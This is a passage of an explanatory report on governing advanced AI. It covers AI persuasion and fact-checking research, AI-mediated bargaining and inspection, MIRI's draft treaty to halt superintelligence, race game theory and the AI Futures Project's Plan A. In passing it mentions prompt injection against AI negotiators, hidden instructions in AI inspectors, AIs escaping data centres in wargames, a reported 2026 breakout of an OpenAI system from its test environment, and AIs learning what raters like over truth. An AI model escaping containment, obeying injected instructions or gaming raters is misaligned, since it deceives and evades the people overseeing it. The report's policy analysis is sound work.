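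*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025) found that after a note appeared, a post got 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than it otherwise would have. Many notes appear only after most of the people who will ever see a post have seen it. AI could write notes faster, and in 2025 X began letting AI systems submit them, with people still rating them. This keeps humans in charge, but an AI that learns from the ratings may learn what raters like instead of what is true. AI systems could also produce more notes than volunteers can read.

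Faster notes would help with a faked video of a president announcing an attack. They would help much less with a dispute about whether superintelligence is dangerous, because no document or photograph settles it and people on both sides can cite true facts.

### Persuasion is easier to measure than truth

The abilities that let AI explain a risk also let it persuade people that a risk isn't real. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make those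 claims less accurate.

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found that this works in elections too. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland shifted opposition voters by around ten points. Participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot for a study, so a real campaign would probably affect each voter less, though it could reach many more.

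Conversation can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) asked people who believed in a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot that responded to the specific evidence they gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Finnveden cites another test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He wants developers to widen that gap, but it may shrink by default because, as Dai said in reply to Buterin, success at persuasion is easier to measure than truth.

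Independent evaluators could supply some of the missing measurements. Finnveden suggests testing whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing it with the AI. He would also consider a law against paying developers to make their AIs favour the payer. He is more cautious about laws against false statements, which could be useful if courts applied them only to blatant falsehoods but could also be used to punish political opponents.

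Getting people to trust AI epistemic tools may be harder than making the tools accurate. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over research, anyone willing to spend enough computing power will eventually be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Voters would then have many excellent AI advisers and many persuasive fraudulent ones to choose from, with no easy way to tell them apart. Finnveden proposes that groups with opposing politics build or check their own truth-seeking AIs. If a socialist party's AI and a conservative party's AI reach the same conclusion about a risk, their voters have a reason to believe it. But both parties might start from the same company's model, in which case the agreement would be only weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

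Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a small step in this direction. It presents three AI systems' forecasts and reasoning alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can later see who was right. Finnveden thinks people should adopt such methods early, while everyone still expects the results to support their side. If a party learns what an AI forecaster will conclude about its favourite policy before agreeing to use one, it may decide not to trust AI forecasters.

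### Would leaders act on what they learned?

Even a tool that always gives the right answer might achieve little, because leaders may not consult it, believe it or act on it. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and 60% of that comes from errors that better knowledge could prevent. If leaders always did all three, the risk would fall to 8%. If they did each only half the time, independently of the others, the tool would prevent an eighth of those errors and the risk would still be 18.5%.

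In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI advisers play a large political role. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, today's forecasting tools develop into a wide range of advisers that voters, politicians and the media use to guide their decisions. These advisers can argue convincingly that a policy will go well and that the alternative is mass poverty or worse. In the scenario, their arguments overcome political gridlock and lead to huge changes, such as paying everyone a citizen's dividend.

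By then, however, the United States and China have already agreed to regulate AI together. To reach that agreement, the scenario assumes that the United States, after several alarming advances in AI, has unusual foresight and makes only good choices. The hardest decision therefore comes before the advisers have shown what they can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full text of the scenario, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

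The AI Futures Project also disagrees with Finnveden about what some key decision-makers believe. Its best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the dangers and are going ahead anyway, perhaps because each thinks a rival would be worse. If so, they would learn little from a better forecast. Finnveden's argument may still hold for legislators, voters and heads of government, who have had less reason to study the dangers and could restrain the companies.

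Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one that he described to 80,000 Hours, AIs at several companies warned everyone they could that the next generation would be very hard to align, and they recommended a pause. The players running the companies told them to go faster, because otherwise their competitors would win. This was one game, and the players were not real executives. But the companies didn't pause even though they had nearly everything that epistemic tools are supposed to provide, including agreement among AIs from rival companies.

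In many of the other exercises, presidents let the situation get out of control and then suddenly tried to shut everything down, often after an incident such as an AI escaping from its data centre. They were usually too late. If real leaders behave the same way, forecasts might be most useful for preparing plans that a government can adopt within days of a shock. Forecasts could also lead governments to take such a shock more seriously, since a minister who dismissed a prediction may find it harder to do so once the predicted accident has happened.

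### Bargaining when knowledge isn't enough

The executives in that game had a reason to keep going, since stopping alone would have given someone else the lead. A deal that stopped everyone at once would remove that reason. Negotiators often miss such deals because they have too little time and too many options. A treaty with 20 open issues and three possible answers to each has about 3.5 billion versions. If ten countries are negotiating, any of 1,023 coalitions might support a given version. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could search many possible agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of them.

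Secrecy is another obstacle. A government that reveals the most it would concede will probably have to concede it. Both sides could tell an AI their real limits in confidence, and the AI would report only whether a deal exists and what it might look like. Suppose Country A would accept a cap on its computing power as low as 40% of the current level, and Country B would accept a cap on A as high as 60%. The AI could propose 50% without revealing either limit.

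Each side would still have a reason to lie to the AI. If A claimed it needed 55%, the proposal would rise to 57.5%. If B also exaggerated and claimed it could accept no more than 45%, the AI would find no deal, although one existed. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure between a buyer and a seller with private information can guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. To get round this, an AI mediator would need other evidence about what each side wants, not just faster computation, and governments might refuse to provide that evidence.

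Most trials of AI negotiation have used simpler settings. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Friendly negotiators reached more agreements, as research on human bargaining would suggest. But some designers also used prompt injection, inserting instructions into a message so that the other side's AI would follow them. A government would be unwise to tell its AI the country's real limits if the AI were vulnerable to this. Together with CICERO's record of making and breaking alliances, these results show that AI can bargain well for its own side, but not whether it can help enemies trust each other.

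That trust would require verification. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose AI inspectors that examine a rival's secrets and report only whether it is keeping the agreement. Human inspectors might remember a weapon design or a training method and take it home, but both governments could watch an AI inspector being erased after each visit. The governments would also have to agree on who builds the inspector, because a hidden instruction could make it ignore one side's cheating or leak what it had seen.

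Tools that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that states might race to commit themselves to harming anyone who resists their demands, or that humanity might bind itself to choices it would later regret. Better coordination could also help a small group take power and keep it. A general planning a coup has to persuade many officers without knowing which of them will report him. A confidential matching tool would solve this problem for him, just as it would for two governments seeking peace. These risks are a reason to speed up public forecasting and fact-checking before private tools for making commitments.

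Even a good inspection system leaves people to decide what its findings mean. If an inspector finds fewer chips in a data centre than the records show, the cause could be a clerical error or a secret project. An official who negotiated the treaty, or who fears a confrontation, has an incentive to choose the harmless explanation. That explanation may also be right most of the time. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a year, one of which involves a real violation. They have a 90% chance of detecting it and raise a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. They can expect about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones a year, so an official who dismissed every alarm would be right about eleven times out of twelve but would never stop a violation.

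## Could states halt the development of superintelligence?

A halt is an enforced stop to AI development above a set limit. States must first agree on that limit and define it in terms of something inspectors can measure, so that inspectors can catch violations. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It contains fifteen articles, along with the reasoning and precedents behind them.

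The draft would stop everyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems, for example to diagnose disease or drive cars. A managed slowdown would instead raise the limit in steps.

### What the treaty would measure

The draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model. Banning models according to what they can do would be better, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves, and the total number of operations measures how much computation this took.

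The draft measures computing hardware in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Under favourable conditions, 16 of them take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

| Limit | What applies above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report the training run in advance, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and accept monitoring |
| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training, which means further training of a model after its main training run |
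| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| 16 H100s or their equivalent | Owners must keep the chips in a registered, monitored facility |

These limits are far below current practice. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, and each took over ten times the computation the treaty would allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about three times the limit. People could keep using all these models, partly because no treaty could recall the ones whose weights anyone can download. The limit on post-training is meant to stop their owners from improving them much.

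Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limits too high could be fatal. The 16-chip limit would not affect ordinary users, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so the treaty depends on knowing where the chips are and what they are being used for.

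### Finding the chips and watching them

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. A technical body would keep the register, organise monitoring and adjust the limits, but either country could veto its decisions.

Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a registered facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

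Large data centres are easy to find. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. For the smaller ones, the authorities would rely on sales records, whistleblowers, sting operations and payments to owners who come forward. Under the proposed timetable, the authorities would register clusters of 100 chips by day 100 but clusters of 16 only in the second year, well after the treaty's deadline.

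Missing a cluster of 16 chips is a small problem, because it would need two years to reach the training limit. But Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the authorities missed 1% of the lower figure and somebody connected those 1,000 chips, the cluster could reach the limit in 12 days and 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first model to pass, in about four months. The resulting model would not be superintelligent, but it would show other members that the register had failed.

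New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to its registered site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and leave.

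Registered chips could keep running existing models. Chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run a finished one, so inspectors could require network connections too slow for training. They could also measure power use, or repeat some of the jobs an owner has declared and check that the results match. If none of this gave inspectors enough confidence that the chips weren't training models, the chips would have to stay off.

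The draft also restricts research, since a control on chips would fail if somebody learned to train dangerous models with far fewer of them. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. This makes a large secret project hard to staff, but a few people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers could escape notice.

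A state that suspects a secret site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection unanimously. Inspections would therefore be weakest in the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, because each could block inspections of its own sites. Both could still use spies and satellites to look for secret sites, and the treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum.

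Members would normally respond to violations with sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face an attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

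### How well have the precedents held?

Scher and colleagues take most of these measures from earlier laws and treaties. They point out that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it will work.

| Part of the draft | Main precedent | How it held |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Washington Naval Treaty (1922), which limited warships, and Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | Navies scrapped dozens of large ships, but Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934. The test treaty entered into force only in 1990, after long disputes over verification |
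| Registering and consolidating chips | START I (1991), which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals | Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and both sides met the limits by 2001 |
| Monitoring factories | INF Treaty (1987), which banned a class of missiles and let inspectors watch former missile factories | Inspections ran for thirteen years. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
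| Monitoring how owners use chips | Inspections and cameras at over 700 nuclear sites | Inspectors investigated undeclared work in Iran and North Korea with help from national intelligence services |
| Restricting research | US Atomic Energy Act (1946), which made nuclear weapons research secret by default | Soviet spies had already obtained key information from the wartime bomb project |
| Challenge inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) | No member used one in the first 25 years |
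| Sanctions and force | Measures against the Iraqi and Iranian weapons programmes | Iran accepted limits in 2015, but Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025 |
| Amendment and withdrawal | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Members have never amended it. North Korea left and tested a bomb in 2006 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the closest parallel. It has 191 members, and only India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons outside it. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, because the world has survived a few more nuclear states. But Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so a treaty to halt its development would have to prevent every case.

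The older treaties also failed slowly. Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaty, and then needed years to build more battleships. A country that abandoned an AI treaty could resume AI development in its existing data centres within hours. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen this delay to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against proposing this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think monitoring would give enough warning.

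### When would a state want to stop?

People who oppose a halt often argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein found between humans and AIs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents states with a different game, a trust dilemma. In the table below, the first payoff in each cell is for the United States.

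| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 / 10 | 0 / 2 |
| United States races | 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

If China races, the United States does better by racing too, since its payoff is 1 instead of 0. But if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing. So both would like to stop if each trusts the other.

The payoff for racing alone is so low because the winner may not benefit. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country, as people who favour a race assume, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Losing control of a machine that powerful would also be very dangerous. If the owners kept control, they could overthrow their own democracy. But a president who thought victory was worth 12 instead of 2 would be back in a prisoner's dilemma,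 so the argument depends on how leaders judge these dangers.

With the payoffs in the table, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival also holds back is above one in nine, so verification could be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one in two.

A selfish state that knows the danger may still race to build superintelligence. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. A treaty that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse that choice, even if American leaders remained just as selfish.

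Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state must fear losing control before it prefers to stop. Their model gives a state that wins by racing a 15% chance of catastrophe and a state that wins after pausing no chance of one. They measure the cost of losing control, *C*, against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

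*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage over the loser (from 0 to 1), *q* is the chance that the rival would win if both chose the same policy, and *σ* measures technological uncertainty, which makes the contest less predictable.

If the two states are equal, the winner takes everything, and *σ* is 0.1, both are willing to pause together once *C* reaches about 1.6, meaning they think losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if *C* reached about 8.9. Between these values, each state would pause only if it trusted the other to do the same. If the loser kept some of the benefits, so that *W* fell to 0.7, the threshold for pausing together would halve to 0.8. A promise to share the gains could therefore make a halt easier.

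The model also suggests that the country in second place is harder to persuade to pause. A state with an 88% chance of winning loses little by being careful, so it will pause whenever its rival does. The rival will pause only if it values *C* at about 3.6 or more, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

Pausing might look better in this model than it is in practice. A state that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe, which assumes that extra time leads to safety. The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a halt harder.

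Human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good, but states act on the danger their leaders perceive. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language version of the paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still prefer to race. A reader replied that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China cares more about spreading cheap AI through its industry. If so, China might give up less by agreeing to a halt than US leaders assume. But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

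Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case, because a project would need enormous, distinctive data centres and no economy depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet. Their reasoning applies much less to the models that the MIRI draft would ban, because the training run that produces a company's next commercial model may also be a step towards superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore see trade secrets, and customers waiting for a better model would lose out too.

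### Would cheaper training defeat the limits?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be trained within the limit of 10²⁴ in about two years, and would need too little computation to be monitored in a little over six. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the requirement about sevenfold.

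The draft's main answer is to restrict research. Developers could also use only approved methods for training runs above 10²², and the technical body could test the resulting models. If the tests showed that smaller runs had become dangerous, the body's director could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require the council's agreement.

These measures work best against gradual progress in declared training runs. A secret breakthrough would give no warning. If progress continued despite the restrictions, the limit on unregistered chips would have to keep falling until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

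The draft is also out of date in one important respect. In August 2025, it seemed reasonable to assume that existing models couldn't do much to speed up AI research, but by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Scher and colleagues had warned that once models can substantially speed up AI research, a treaty must control how people use them as well as stop new training. Slow network connections wouldn't prevent such use, because a registered data centre could obey every limit on training while running thousands of copies of a model that does AI research. Inspectors would have to know what the copies were working on, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

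### What if some states stay outside?

If only the most careful developers halted, the less careful ones would take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might take a couple of years to catch up.

Members would therefore pressure other countries to join by refusing to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, though non-members might still rent monitored chips over the internet. Few countries could build their own supply chain, so this should work against most non-members.

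China is the main exception, and American policy may be making it a bigger one. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He thought China was probably many years behind. The controls may preserve an American lead for now, but if China succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor a second supply chain, and the United States will lose some leverage in negotiations.

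### Could enforcement cause war or tyranny?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The draft treaty permits this as a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but countries outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise.

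Katzke and Futerman think states would rarely need force, because no rational government would build superintelligence if it trusted others not to. Scher and colleagues have good reason to disagree, because the most worrying government is one that wrongly believes it can build superintelligence safely. Such a government won't see any reason to hold back voluntarily, but it might still fear an airstrike.

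The threat is least credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If China discovered a secret American project, the council couldn't condemn it without the American vote. China would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power, much as it would under MAIM. A treaty would still help, because inspections might reveal the project earlier and the limits would make clear what counted as cheating. Scher and colleagues suggest making withdrawal harder by installing switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. Using a switch would be less dangerous than launching a missile, but each country would have to trust the other not to use it in an unrelated crisis.

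The danger of tyranny comes from the monitoring. A government that interviews scientists, tracks their jobs and bans some of their research could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty creates some risk of this abuse, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already watch dangerous work closely. For example, the United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

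Unlike power plant inspectors, though, who check equipment, some of the draft's inspectors would check what people think about and publish. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. But the case for accepting the remaining risk is strong only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon. If it were many decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time before getting any protection from them.

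Smaller countries would also object that the United States and China could amend the whole treaty whenever they both agreed, while other members could only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. This arrangement would let the treaty keep up with the technology, but nearly 200 countries would be asked to accept it.

### Is there any political will?

Scher and colleagues say that governments were not ready for such a treaty in 2025. The public may be closer to ready. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

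In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The name is misleading because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

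The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Xi also called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which seems to include a treaty with foreign inspectors in American data centres.

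Other governments have asked for more. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

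Guterres didn't propose a halt, though common baselines could eventually include a limit on training. In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence that November. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

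Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration and early research on verification. The two powers would then set up secure channels and tell each other about large training runs before negotiating limits. The agreements of 2026 resemble parts of the first two stages. But neither country has accepted a limit on training, and Bessent said the Shenzhen agreement would not affect their competition for AI supremacy. Arms-control talks have often begun with modest steps like these, though the START negotiations took nine years.

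MIRI replies that political will is often missing until it suddenly appears, for example after a crisis or a near miss. This fits the exercises run by Kokotajlo's team, in which presidents often decided on a shutdown suddenly and too late. A treaty drafted in advance would save them some time, and they could put inspectors into the largest data centres almost at once. But registering the clusters of 100 chips would still take about 100 days on Scher and colleagues' timetable. Governments that want to be able to halt quickly would therefore have to start tracking chips before they decide on a halt.

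## Could states slow AI development without stopping it?

Once governments know where the chips are, they can choose a managed slowdown instead of ending all large training runs. They would raise the limit on AI capability in steps, as they learned to control each new level. Meanwhile, people would get better medicines and cheaper goods, and safety researchers would have stronger AIs to help them.

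The most detailed plan of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready, but can't prevent it. The plan is written as a year-by-year story because Kokotajlo and his co-authors believe that many AI policies prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In the story, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but doesn't predict it.

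### From a deal to a handover

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 US election, and the United States then proposes joint regulation to China. China accepts, partly because it shares American fears about AI and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie. Both countries pause new training while inspectors locate the chips. The inspectors would find an estimated 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten.

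In Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) account of an interview with Kokotajlo, training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments gain time by preventing AIs from rapidly designing their own successors. Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Advanced AI spreads across many companies and countries. Governments keep the process reversible, so that a failed deal wouldn't leave the world in more danger than before.

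This plan relies heavily on open research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that a small government regulator might lack expertise or fall under the influence of the companies it supervises. If outside scientists can also see how a company trains its AI, they can point out a dangerous method or discover that the company has secretly trained a popular chatbot to favour one candidate in an election. Published methods also help other companies catch up, which makes it harder for one government or chief executive to control all the best AI.

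The United States and China raise the capability ceiling together, at the same rate. They rely mainly on more computing power instead of better training methods, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back a published idea. In the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts, the two countries stop raising the ceiling. The AIs then work on alignment in closely guarded data centres, under constant supervision, because nobody yet knows whether to trust them. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers probably couldn't solve alignment by themselves in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do it in a few years.

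The pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Once it is solved, governments would hand part of their authority to the AIs, in about 2040. Political leaders would still make everyday decisions, but an aligned AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The AIs would then start work on superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten argues that people should let them take until 2100 if they want that long to do it safely.

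Life would change quickly even during the slowdown. The participating countries would cap economic growth at one doubling per year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid work.

Slowing development further would have its own risks. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START limits on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before they expired in 2026, and an AI agreement may not last any longer. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper every year. A long delay would leave people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, which aligned AI might help prevent.

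### Plan A among the alternatives

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors the AI Futures Project credits, had already sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI into Plans A to D, ordered by how much political will exists and how much lead time this leaves for safety work. *AI 2040* uses the same letters for the choices open to the United States and adds Plan S, for "shut it all down".

| Plan | What happens | Time gained for safety |
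|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | Almost none |
| C | The United States slows down but keeps a lead over China | A few months |
| B | The United States also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | More than under C, if it works |
| A | The United States and China slow down together and verify it | About ten years |
| S | The United States and China stop frontier development | As long as the agreement lasts |

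Plan C gains so little time because Kokotajlo estimates that American companies are only about six months ahead. Plan B might gain more, but with a greater risk of war.

The authors' 5% to 20% chance is for Plan A or something like it. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports a range of 3% to 15% for Plan A itself and 25% to 50% for Plan D. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A.

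### The danger of unused computing power

While the deal limits what AI can do, the world keeps making chips. This creates an overhang, a store of computing power or methods that would allow a sudden jump in capability if the limit failed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. If the deal collapsed, someone could use all the new chips to let AIs design their own successors, and the resulting runaway advance would be much faster than if there had never been a deal.

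Suppose each tenfold rise in computing power makes the process *s* times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor of *G*, the process then speeds up by a factor of

*s*^(log₁₀ *G*).

Forethought takes its value of 5 for *s* from the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo later suggested a value of about 3 to Lawfare. Under Plan A, computing power grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The table shows what would happen to a runaway advance that would have taken a year in 2030.

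| If the deal fails in | Growth in computing power | Speed-up and duration if *s* = 5 | Speed-up and duration if *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times, about two weeks | 9 times, about six weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times, about 14 hours | About 80 times, four to five days |

The problem is less extreme with Kokotajlo's figure, but five days is still very little time for one government to notice another cheating and decide what to do.

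Unused training methods would also accumulate, because companies would publish new ones that the participating countries then forbid them to use. A country that broke the deal could apply all of these methods at once. Over time, more countries and companies would have enough chips to try this, and each would have a reason to go first, since a rival might otherwise have superintelligence within a week.

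How much this matters depends on what would have happened without Plan A. If a runaway advance was coming anyway and was 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up would do little extra harm. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the runaway advance, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to remove.

### Would anyone destroy the chips?

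The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending encrypted permission. If the deal failed, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had before it began.

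Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might attack each other's data centres anyway, and that firing missiles at each other's territory could start a world war. Destroying machines in Mongolia and Canada would be less dangerous. He considers the arrangement a fail-safe and thinks Plan A could go ahead without it, but at greater risk.

Forethought has doubts because detecting a violation could take days, and by then the runaway advance might be over. The cheating country could also copy its new model elsewhere before it lost its data centres, or send troops to defend them.

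Forethought worries most that if one side broke the deal, the other would choose not to enforce it. If the United States cheated in 2040, for example, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. The same fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear attack would discourage China from enforcing the deal.

The exchange would also leave China in a worse position. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, a ratio of less than two to one. But each country would also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. The United States would hold 80% of those chips and China 8%, so the ratio after the destruction would be ten to one.

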